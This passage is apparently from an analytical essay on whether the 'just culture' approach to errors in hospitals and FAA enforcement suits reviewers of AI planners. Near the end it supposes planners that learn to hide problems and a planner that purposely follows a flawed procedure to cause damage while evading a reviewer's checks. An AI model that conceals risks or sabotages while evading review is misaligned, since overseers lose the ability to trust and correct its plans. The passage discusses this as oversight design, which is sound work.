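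The researchers chose cases near the boundaries, so agreement on ordinary incidents may be higher. Their classification was a consensus among experts, not an independent standard. Even so, the middle of this scale seems as hard to apply as the middle of the Code's. Participants did better at separating two acts within one incident. In a film set in a nursing home, 56 per cent called it an honest error when an assistant prepared the wrong medicine, and 73 per cent called it at-risk behaviour when someone gave the medicine to the wrong resident.

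#### Does it make anyone safer?

The evidence that just culture improves safety is weak. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 American hospitals, the vast majority of which said they had adopted it. Edwards found no improvement in the extent to which staff felt they could make an error without being punished, and no link between adopting just culture and a hospital's quality ratings. More than half of the hospitals still told Edwards that it had helped, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*. Some hospitals may have done better than average. *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Results*, a 2016 webcast by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality agency, presented projects that had improved staff ratings on punishment for errors,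 but AHRQ picked successful projects, so they don't show what usually happens.

Aviation has changed its practice more visibly. In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began to answer most violations with counselling, training or changes to procedures if the person was willing and able to comply. The FAA office that oversees most of the industry closed 4,998 enforcement actions in 2012 and 881 in 2019. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that the FAA still penalises reckless, intentional or criminal conduct, and may also do so when it identifies a significant safety risk. The FAA therefore considers the danger as well as the kind of fault, and a reviewer of plans should do the same.

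Fewer penalties don't prove that flying became safer, and the auditors found that the FAA had not evaluated whether it did. They did hear encouraging accounts. AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, reports that FAA field staff found companies more willing to work on the root causes of violations, and that some companies no longer felt they had to hide things. The FAA has since assessed the programme every year, and in 2025 GAO accepted that this met its recommendation. One goal in those assessments is that people correct the violations the FAA finds, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether there are fewer accidents.

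#### Would it suit a planner?

Just culture depends heavily on persuading people to report their mistakes. A nurse may stay silent for fear of losing her job, and a planner may learn to stay silent if training penalises it for disclosing a problem. Developers should therefore penalise the concealment of a risk more heavily than the risk itself. How well that would work for planners is unknown, and the hospital results suggest that adopting a policy on paper may change little.

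The three-category scale also has no separate category for someone who wants to do harm. Hospitals can manage without one because such people are rare and the police deal with them. A reviewer of AI planners can't rely on the police, and she needs different defences against a reckless planner and a purposeful one. She could borrow "at-risk" for planners that habitually skip safeguards, but she should keep purpose as a separate grade. Marx mentions a kind of employee who knowingly follows a flawed procedure to damage the organisation. A planner that did the same would break no rule, so a reviewer who looked only for skipped safeguards would approve its plan.
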